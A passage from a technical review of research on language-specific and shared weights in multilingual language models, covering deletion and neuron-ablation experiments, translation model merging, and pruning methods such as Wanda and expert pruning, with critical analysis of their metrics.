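| After 200,000 Chinese samples, deleted weights free to change | 5.6 | 449 |
| After 200,000 Chinese samples, deleted weights kept at zero | 6.2 | 5,302 |

In the third row, training on 2,000 samples of Chinese restored the model's English almost completely. Those samples could not have taught it English, so most of its English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights. The model needed the deleted weights to use that knowledge. Deleting weights therefore shows whether a model depends on them, but the weights it depends on are not always where it stores the knowledge.

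The model relearned Chinese but not English when the deleted weights were kept at zero. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the top weights connect languages. The comparison at 200,000 samples is less clear, because by then even the model whose weights were free to change had lost much of its English.

### Outlier dimensions

Much of this fragility comes from a few outlier dimensions, which are fixed positions in the model's representation of each token where the numbers are far larger than elsewhere. The 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 represents each token by 5,120 numbers at every layer. Zhang and colleagues found that positions 2100 and 4743 were the two most important in this version.

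Resetting a single normalisation weight, which scales the number at position 2100 in the first layer, made the 13-billion-weight model useless. Multiplying this weight by 4 raised perplexity to 258 and made the model continue a sentence about Fudan University with nonsense. One likely reason the weight matters so much is that normalisation divides the whole list of numbers by its overall size, so changing a very large number rescales all the others.

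To see how much of the damage came from these two positions, Zhang and colleagues deleted the highest-ranking rows and columns of the matrices, once including the outliers and once sparing them. In the feed-forward layers, deleting three of them raised perplexity to 33,996 when the outliers were included and to 6.7 when they were spared. In the attention heads, perplexity was 44.4 in both cases. When they deleted ten in both kinds of layers, the model collapsed even with the outliers spared. The two positions therefore account for most of the damage in the feed-forward layers but not for all of the shared weights' importance.

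Outlier dimensions are mainly a nuisance in a search like Xu and colleagues', because they are important to every language and so can inflate the correlation between any two. Removing the overlaps keeps these dimensions out of the single-language sets.

Knowing which weights are shared is also useful in further training. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 further on Arabic at a high learning rate, its perplexity on Chinese rose to 563. When they froze the top 5% of shared weights, it rose only to 91, and the model learned Arabic equally well.

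### Deletions and brain recordings

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) judged deletions by how well a model's activations then predicted brain activity. They used two sizes each of LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with about 7 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on novels in English, Chinese or French, and scored every weight by its magnitude times the sum of its absolute gradients.

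Their shared set was the 1% of weights with the highest total over the three languages, chosen separately in each layer and component. To find weights specific to English, they converted each language's scores to percentile ranks and subtracted the higher of the other two ranks from the English one:

$$S_{\text{English}} = P_{\text{English}} - \max(P_{\text{Chinese}}, P_{\text{French}})$$

Subtracting percentile ranks keeps out weights that English shares with French, but it can also score a weight above one that matters far more for English. A weight at the 60th percentile for English and the 10th for the other languages scores 0.50, while one at the 99th and 80th scores only 0.19. The choice of novels could also affect which weights end up in each set, because *Jane Eyre* and *Les Misérables* differ in more than language.

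The brain data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language for about 100 minutes in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. For each small volume of the brain, Cui and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the signal from the language model's final-layer activations for the same words. They then correlated the linear model's predictions with recordings they had not used for fitting. They repeated this after each deletion.

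Deleting the shared weights reduced the whole-brain correlation by 60.32% on average. Deleting one language's weights had smaller effects, which were largest in native speakers of that language. Deleting the English or French weights also affected native speakers of the other language more than Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues show the match between deleted language and native language in brain maps for one Mistral model and in maps averaged over all six models, but they don't report an overall percentage as they do for the shared weights.

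The large effect of deleting the shared weights is less informative than the small effects of deleting one language's weights. In one Qwen model, deleting the shared weights raised perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that badly damaged would probably predict brain activity worse whatever the deleted weights did. Cui and colleagues also deleted random weights as a control, but show the results only in a chart. They acknowledge that this control does not settle whether general damage explains the effect, and suggest comparing deletions that damage next-word prediction equally. The single-language deletions left the models working, so general damage is a less likely explanation for a difference between matching and non-matching listeners.

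### Weights for mathematics in four languages

A model could also share an ability between languages even if it has separate weights for their words and grammar. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that three language models use for mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi. They scored each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, which doesn't require a gradient. For each language, they selected the weights that scored highest on school mathematics problems, excluding those that also scored high on general questions.

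They measured the overlap between two languages by intersection over union. If each original selection keeps a share p of the weights at random, the expected overlap after the subtraction is about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2-p(1-p)}$$

or 0.5% when p is 1%. The measured overlaps were well above chance in most layers, highest in the middle of the model, and lower in the first and last few layers. Shomali and colleagues conclude that languages partly share the weights for mathematics.

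The chance level is probably too low, though, because every language's scores contain the same weight magnitudes. Shomali and colleagues also translated the same problems into each language and kept the mathematical expressions unchanged, so some of the text was identical across languages.

Differences in set size also affect the comparison. English had the largest sets and Hindi the smallest. If the English set were twice as large as the Hindi set, their overlap could not exceed 50% even if it contained every Hindi weight. Shomali and colleagues point out that this may be why Hindi overlapped more with German and French than with English. They also suggest that Hindi, German and French may share weights that English does not use, but the overlaps alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

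Setting the mathematics weights to zero generally lowered accuracy on mathematics much more than on reading comprehension. Deleting random parts of a set lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to the number of weights removed, so the effect did not come from a few crucial weights. In one case, however, deleting about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B raised its accuracy in English, mainly because the model then followed the required answer format more often. A change in a test score after a deletion therefore does not always reflect the ability the test is meant to measure.

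### Active neurons and necessary neurons

Many searches for language-specific neurons rely on activity. A common method, LAPE, records how often each neuron is active in each language and selects those whose activity is most concentrated in a few languages. Le and Li (2026) object in *CRANE* that a neuron can be active mainly on Vietnamese without being necessary for Vietnamese.

CRANE traces each prediction back through the network and divides it among the neurons according to their contributions. It then selects neurons whose contributions in one language have a high kurtosis, meaning a few texts with extreme values account for much of the variation. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the size of the contributions, so a neuron that never contributes much can also be selected. Le and Li therefore treat the selected neurons as candidates and test them by setting their outputs to zero.

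The table shows some of their results for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights. All three tests are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would get about 25% of answers right.

| Neurons switched off | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | Vietnamese accuracy | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.08 |
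| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.47 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% | 0.00 |
| Random, Chinese control | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 0.15 |

The LAPE neurons for Vietnamese were unnecessary for this test, which supports the objection. But the CRANE neurons are not very selective either. Switching off the English ones removed 11.0 of English's 20.8 points above guessing and 9.1 of Vietnamese's 12.2, a larger share. Switching off the Chinese ones also harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese, and these neurons scored lower than random ones, although Le and Li describe CRANE's scores as consistently higher.

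The last column combines two quantities. If Δ is the drop in the chosen language, Δ_max the largest drop in any other language and S the original score in the chosen language, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta_{\max}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the Vietnamese neurons, precision is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, recall is 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40, and F1 is 0.47.

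This measure increases with overall damage as well as with selectivity. If three languages start with equal scores and a deletion halves all of them, the deletion is not selective, but precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, which is higher than any result in the table. A deletion that reduces every language's score to zero has an F1 of 0.67, the same as one that halves the chosen language's score and leaves the others unchanged.

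The problem also appears in Le and Li's data. They switched off the same Vietnamese neurons in the chat version of LLaMA-2, which has had further training. The Vietnamese score fell by 12.0 points and the English score by only 2.9, so the effect was much more selective than in the original model. Yet F1 was lower, at 0.43, because Vietnamese lost a smaller share of its score. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.80, which reflects the difference better.

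### Comparing whole distributions of activity

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses another weakness of LAPE, which counts a neuron as active whenever its value is positive and otherwise ignores the value. A neuron that is always positive but much higher in Japanese would look the same in every language. The newer method compares the full distributions of a neuron's values in seven languages. For languages a and b, the overlap is

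$$\int \min\big(p_a(v),\, p_b(v)\big)\, dv$$

where p_a(v) is the density of value v in language a. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method splits the languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It keeps the neurons with the clearest separation.

The test replaces each selected neuron's value with its average in the other languages, instead of setting it to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the loss by an average of 1.198 in the chosen language, which more than triples perplexity, and by 0.006 in the others. The ratio of the two increases, called selectivity, is about 200. Moving random neurons from the same layers equally far, measured in standard deviations, raised the loss by 0.013 both in the chosen language and in the others, so the size of the change does not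 explain the damage in the chosen language.

The very small damage to the other languages is partly a result of the replacement method. In a French text, a neuron chosen for Japanese receives a value close to its usual one for French, so little changes. Setting it to zero could change much more. Replacement tests whether a neuron's unusual value in Japanese matters, whereas deletion tests whether the neuron matters at all. The selectivity of 200 is therefore not comparable with the results of Zhang and colleagues or Le and Li.

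Accuracy on practical tasks also fell in the chosen language, by 4.9 points on reading comprehension and 9.4 on mathematics, with almost no loss in the other languages. The LAPE neurons worked better here than in Le and Li's tests, lowering the two scores by 2.8 and 7.0 points with much smaller losses in other languages. A neuron's activity can therefore be a useful clue that a language needs it, though it does not prove this. The two experiments used different models and interventions, so it is unclear which difference explains the better result.

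Chinese was the exception, as changing the neurons assigned exclusively to it raised its loss by only 0.01. Most neurons associated with Chinese (93%) were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese. A search that allows only one language per neuron would have missed the 232 neurons assigned to both Chinese and Japanese. Changing these neurons raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

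The sets for Chinese were also the weakest in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Le and Li, but sharing weights or neurons with Japanese cannot directly explain this. Neither group used Japanese to choose the sets, so neither would have excluded weights or neurons for being important to Japanese.

### Merging specialised translation models

Changing the neurons that a language depends on doesn't necessarily improve the model. In *Language-specific neurons do not facilitate cross-lingual transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer abilities from one language to another by replacing these neurons' activations or fine-tuning only these neurons. According to Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, the gains were inconsistent.

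Gain and colleagues themselves studied a related practical question, and they measured translation directly. They fine-tuned separate copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, with one copy per direction. They then merged copies into a single model without further training. In the simplest method, this means adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to each weight:

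$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ_i for those of copy i, and α_i for how much that copy counts. If each language had changed its own separate weights, this would work well, because the changes would not collide.

| Average BLEU over four languages | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
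| Separate copy for each direction | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| Four copies merged, best method | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| One model trained on all four directions | 17.9 | 11.2 |

Merging preserved about half of the improvement when all the copies translated into English, but less than a tenth when each translated into a different language. When translating from English, three of the four merging methods scored about the same as the original model or worse.

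The original model's weak translation made this worse but was only part of the cause. The original model already scored 19.4 from English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, yet the best merged model reached only 20.9, while the separate copies averaged 24.8. A single model trained on all four languages together also scored 24.8. The four languages can therefore share one set of weights without loss, and the difficulty is in combining changes that were learned separately.

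Gain and colleagues found that the copies used largely the same neurons, with similar frequencies, and differed mostly in the last layer. They compared the copies on a scale where 1 means that two models arrange the same sentences in the same way. In the last layer, while producing a translation, copies with different target languages averaged 0.10 to 0.25, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for copies that all wrote English.

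Replacing the last five layers of the merged model with those of the copy for the target language raised BLEU for translation out of English from 3.6 to 7.2. Replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 4.2. The last layers are a good place to keep languages separate, but replacing them closed only a quarter of the gap to the separate copies, so the other layers must matter too.

A model can specialise in Hindi without having neurons used only for Hindi. Two copies of the model can use the same neuron with different incoming and outgoing weights. Activity counts would show the neuron as shared, but a search by individual weights might detect the difference.

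### From next-word prediction to translation

The deletion experiments described here all measured next-word prediction, question answering or brain activity, not translation. The distribution-aware study uses sentences from FLORES, a translation test set, but only to measure how well the model predicts each sentence in its own language. Two findings probably still apply to translation because they also appear in translation models. A small group of weights is essential to every language, and languages with similar text tend to share specialised parts, as He and colleagues' masks for Farsi and Arabic suggested.

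These deletions do not show the difference between source and target languages. That difference is large in the merging experiment, and NLLB-200's experts also differed more between languages in the decoder than in the encoder. The Russian set in LLaMA-2 could be mainly weights for reading Russian or mainly weights for writing it.

Translation also involves separate steps that may use different weights. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studied these steps in three language models by copying one layer's activations from one prompt into another during short translations. In one example, Llama 3 was translating "green car" into French and received activations from a prompt that translated "red chair" into Dutch. The correct next word was *voiture*, because French puts the noun first. With activations from layer 14, the model favoured *verte*, the French word for "green", putting the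 adjective first as Dutch does. From layer 17 it favoured the Dutch word for "green", and from layer 19 the Dutch word for "red".

Word order changed before the language of the word, and the meaning changed last. This sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the effect on word order alone was usually modest. Some attention heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse influenced word order without favouring a particular language. Deleting such a head could make it look specific to French, even though it is used for any language that puts the noun first.

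Deleting the Russian set of weights and then translating between Russian and English in both directions would show which role those weights play. Including Ukrainian and Spanish would show whether translation and perplexity worsen in the same pattern across languages. The weights are already known and the experiment needs no further training, but LLaMA-2 would have to translate these languages well enough for a drop to be measurable.

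## Pruning large language models with text in one language

Zhang and colleagues deleted the weights that mattered most for one language, whereas pruning for compression removes the weights that matter least. Because retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, many current methods prune it in one step, using a small sample of text, called the calibration text, to decide which weights matter. If that text is all in German, the pruned model should keep the weights that matter for German. Comparing it with a model calibrated on Chinese might then show which weights the model uses for each language.

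### Scoring weights by their inputs

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced the method that most of this work builds on, called Wanda. It runs the calibration text through the model and measures the size of each input to a layer, ‖X_j‖, which is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over all tokens. The weight from input j to output i then gets the score

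$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Wanda compares the weights feeding into each output separately and removes those with the lowest scores, typically half. It prunes layer by layer, so each layer's inputs come from layers it has already pruned.

Removing one weight changes the output by −W_ij x_j on each token. The squares of these changes add up to W_ij²‖X_j‖², the square of Wanda's score, so the score measures exactly how much a layer's output changes when one weight is removed. Sun and colleagues compare this to applying Optimal Brain Damage to each neuron's output instead of the model's loss. Wanda's score can be computed from forward passes alone, without gradients.

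Magnitude pruning does not account for input size, which matters in large language models because a few outlier dimensions have values about 100 times larger than the rest. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in the layers of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning.

The invented example below shows one output with four incoming weights, two of which must be pruned. The last column uses calibration text that is half Zulu and half Wolof.

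| Input | Weight | Input size, Zulu | Input size, Wolof | Zulu score | Wolof score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| B | −0.6 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.1 | 40 | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Pruning with Zulu text removes the weights from inputs A and C, while pruning with Wolof text removes those from B and C. Pruning with a mixture of the two also removes the weights from B and C, even though B is the second most important input for Zulu. Magnitude pruning would remove the weights from C and D, although D has a large effect in both languages.

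### What the score leaves out

On a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight W_ij is x_j δ_i, where δ_i is the gradient with respect to output i. Multiplying the weight by its gradient therefore gives W_ij x_j δ_i, and Wanda omits δ_i. On one token, this omission does not affect the ranking of weights leading to the same output, because they all share the same δ_i.

Over several tokens, using the gradient can change the ranking of weights that lead to the same output. Suppose two such weights both equal 1. The first weight's input is 10 on one token and 0 on the next, and the second weight's input is 0 and then 3. If δ_i is 0 on the first token and 0.2 on the second, Wanda scores the weights 10 and 3 and removes the second. Weight times gradient scores them 0 and 0.6 and removes the first. Removing the first is better here because small changes to the output on the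 first token do not affect the loss. But slopes of opposite sign can cancel within a batch, which does not happen with Wanda because it does not use gradients.

A more serious limitation for locating language-specific weights is that Wanda can find inputs that are larger in one language, but not a specialised weight among the thousands applied to the same input. Dividing a weight's Zulu score by its Wolof score cancels the weight's magnitude and leaves only the ratio of the two input sizes, which is the same for every weight applied to that input. In the table, the weight from A scores five times as high for Wolof as for Zulu, but so does every other weight in the layer that is applied to A.

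Pruning the same percentage of weights from each output also hides differences between languages. At 50% pruning, a neuron needed only for Chinese keeps half of its incoming weights even if the calibration text is entirely Zulu.

### Calibrating in the target language

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested how much the calibration language matters. The results here come from the revised version of the study. They pruned half of the weights in the chat versions of Llama-3 and Aya-23, a model family built for many languages. The calibration text was in Arabic, German, English, Spanish, Russian, Swahili or Chinese. They used Wanda and SparseGPT, a slower method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those removed.

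The table shows results for the 8-billion-weight Aya-23 after pruning with SparseGPT. Reading comprehension is accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice test with four options.

| Test language | Perplexity, English calibration | Perplexity, own-language calibration | Comprehension, English calibration | Comprehension, own-language calibration | Comprehension before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
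| Arabic | 16.2 | 10.7 | 67.4% | 70.2% | 79.1% |
| German | 14.9 | 12.7 | 70.7% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Spanish | 19.6 | 16.9 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 82.3% |
| Russian | 20.1 | 15.2 | 70.2% | 71.7% | 76.3% |
| Chinese | 30.6 | 21.6 | 72.9% | 71.9% | 81.6% |

Calibrating in the test language lowered perplexity by 14 to 34%. Comprehension scores rose in three languages and fell in two, never by more than 2.8 points, and each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points.

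Across all the multiple-choice tasks, calibrating on the test language gave the best result of the seven calibration languages in 58% of comparisons for Llama-3 and 46% for Aya-23, compared with 14% expected by chance. It did better in about two thirds of pairwise comparisons with the other languages. It is therefore a sensible default, though it often does not give the best result.

After pruning, the model did worse on questions it had to answer from memory, whichever language the calibration text was in. Llama-3's score in German, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 27.0 to 10.4 with Chinese calibration text, the best result, and to 10.3 with German text.

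Some of the task scores are hard to interpret. The unpruned 8-billion-weight Llama-3 scored only 42.1% on English comprehension, but 70.1% after pruning with Wanda using German text. Pruning cannot have taught the model to read English, so the test probably also measures how well a model handles the question format.

### Masks and neurons after pruning

To explain why perplexity and task results diverged, Kurz and colleagues split the model's internal representations into a language-specific part and a part shared across languages. Pruning changed the language-specific part less when the calibration text was in the test language, especially in the early and final layers. The shared part changed by about the same amount whatever the calibration language. They suggest that knowledge and reasoning depend on the shared part, which would fit the task results but remains a hypothesis.

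They also compared the weights that SparseGPT removed from Llama-3 when it used German, English or Chinese text. To reduce noise, they counted only the weights removed with all three samples of a given language. In the first layer's query, key and value matrices, which determine how attention mixes tokens, the overlap between languages (intersection over union) was above 0.95. It was lower in the matrices that produce the output of the attention and feed-forward blocks, particularly in early and late layers.

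Chance alone would give an overlap of 0.33, and the shared weight magnitudes raise this baseline further. The low overlaps are also partly noise, since masks from different samples of the same language disagreed considerably in the attention output matrices, especially after the 20th layer.

The results for neurons were somewhat different. Kurz and colleagues used LAPE to rank Llama-3's feed-forward neurons by how language-specific their activity is. After pruning with German text, the most language-specific neurons showed the largest changes in how often they were active, but the average size of their outputs hardly changed. Most of these neurons are rarely active, so small changes in activity can greatly alter their scores. If a neuron is active on 1% of German tokens and 0.1% of others, raising both rates by half a percentage point cuts the ratio between them from 10 to 2.5. The same rise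 makes almost no difference for a neuron active on half of all tokens.

A German mask keeps weights whose inputs are large on German text, but many of those inputs are large in every language, so the mask does not isolate German-specific weights. Better candidates for a deletion test would be the weights that the masks from every German sample keep and the other languages' masks remove.

### Good perplexity, lost abilities

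Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text don't test knowledge or reasoning. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token text each depend on a fact, and pruning lowers the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.05. Each adds 2.30 to the total loss, so the average rises by 0.023 and perplexity by only 2.3%. The model would still get most questions about those facts wrong.

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage as well. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), pruning half of Qwen3-8B's weights with Wanda lowered accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Of the questions that the intact model could answer both freely and from a list, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but no longer produce it for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English.

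In such cases the first token of the right answer usually still ranked high among the possible next tokens, with a median rank of 3.5, but a model that always picks the top token misses it unless it ranks first. Across nine languages, pruning lowered the accuracy of top-token answers from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that at least one of ten random samples contained the right answer hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points.

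As with LLaMA-2's shared weights, the deleted weights may not have stored the knowledge but only helped the model put the right answer first. Calibrating on nine languages instead of English alone improved both kinds of answer but barely narrowed the gap between them, from 43.8 points to 43.6.

### Adding differences between languages to the score

Mixed calibration text can hide a weight that only one language needs, as with input B in the example. Choenni and Titov (2025), in *M-Wanda*, tried to correct this with the score

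$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \big(\|X_j\|_2 + \lambda V_j\big) \cdot P_j$$

V_j is the variance of the input's average value between languages, divided by its typical variance within a language. It is large when the input differs consistently between languages, and λ sets how much V_j counts. P_j is the share of tokens on which the input is not close to zero, so inputs that are rarely active get a lower score.

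M-Wanda also prunes some layers more than others. It correlates each layer's average inputs between languages and removes fewer weights from layers where the correlations are high and stable. With an overall target of removing 50% of the weights, most models in the study could lose between 46% and 54% in any one layer.

On six models and 15 languages, M-Wanda lowered average perplexity by 2 to 7% compared with Wanda. In the 8-billion-weight Llama-3, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 56.6% to 57.8%. Most of the improvement in perplexity came from the second change:

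| Llama-3 size | Wanda | Wanda with M-Wanda's layer percentages | Full M-Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 63.29 | 60.50 | 59.56 |
| 3 billion | 26.42 | 24.61 | 24.56 |
| 8 billion | 19.59 | 18.61 | 18.57 |

In the largest model, the new score contributed 0.04 of the total reduction in perplexity of 1.02, less than the variation of about 0.2 between calibration samples. The intact model's perplexity was 11.38, so M-Wanda reversed only about an eighth of the increase caused by pruning with Wanda.

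M-Wanda prunes a smaller percentage of weights from layers that represent languages similarly, so its success is better evidence that shared layers matter than that language-specific weights do. It also lowered perplexity by 6% on 15 languages missing from the calibration text, including Zulu and Swahili.

### Keeping the weights that translation uses

Calibration text can represent a task instead of a language. In *Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models for Multilingual Inference*, Kim, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) gave three multilingual models prompts containing four example translations. Up to the middle layers, some dimensions had large values on these prompts but not on prompts with sentences in only one language.

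They then used Wanda to remove 30% of the weights. On translation from 14 languages into English, the model XGLM scored 24.3 BLEU before pruning. After pruning, it scored 23.9 to 24.1 with calibration on translation prompts and 23.2 to 23.5 with calibration on single-language prompts. For Swahili-to-English translation, calibration on French–English prompts gave 20.9 BLEU, the same as on Swahili–English prompts, while calibration on Swahili text alone gave 20.2.

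The weights responsible for the difference therefore seem to serve translation in general rather than one language pair. But the translation prompts were also the only ones that contained two languages. Testing prompts with unrelated sentences in the same two languages would show whether translation itself matters.

Pruning with translation prompts also helped on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With French–English prompts, XGLM's average accuracy in 14 languages other than English rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. Guessing would give 33.3%. The second model, mGPT, improved less.

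The third model, BLOOM, gained almost nothing until Kim and colleagues multiplied each score by the ratio of the input's size on translation prompts to its size on Python code. Its best average was then 41.7%, compared with 41.2% before pruning. This modified score resembles a specificity score, but it also includes the weight's magnitude and the size of its input, so it does not favour weights that hardly matter. Replacing the Python code with text in other languages would turn it into a score for language-specific inputs.

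### Removing whole experts

The calibration language can matter much more when pruning removes whole experts from mixture-of-experts models. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) applies a method called REAP to four such models. REAP multiplies each expert's gate weight by the size of its output, then averages the result over the tokens the expert receives. An expert that receives no calibration tokens scores zero.

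Using English text to prune a quarter of the experts lowered reading comprehension by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. Across all settings, including those that removed half of the experts, pruning with Lithuanian text instead of English text gave comprehension scores that were on average 25.5 points higher in Lithuanian and 2.5 points higher in English. The benefit was even larger with European Parliament proceedings that had the same content in both languages, so subject matter does not explain it.

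Pruning with English text and pruning with Lithuanian text kept 90 to 94% of the same experts, compared with 75% by chance. In three of the four models, switching from Wikipedia to parliamentary text changed which experts were kept at least as much as switching language did, but affected quality far less, so which experts differ matters more than how many. In the last layers, the eight most used experts in each layer received 55 to 72% of Lithuanian selections but 19 to 39% of English ones, and pruning with English text removed some of these eight.

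A similar problem arises when pruning whole layers. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that late layers scored lower in importance with English text than with Hindi, Marathi or Tamil text. The layer rankings correlated highly between languages, but they differed enough to change which layers the method removed.

*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes the evidence on calibration language as split, because English calibration text worked well for seven languages when other researchers pruned experts from gpt-oss-20b. All seven have plenty of training text. Lithuanian has much less, which may explain the different result, but the models and pruning settings also differed.

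Experts that survive pruning calibrated on several languages may not be specific to those languages. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) calibrated its pruning on translations between English and four other languages. As pruning increased, translation quality for Russian, Mandarin and Spanish, which were not in the calibration text, followed the same pattern as for the four calibration languages. A model calibrated only on translation out of English also remained good at translating into English.
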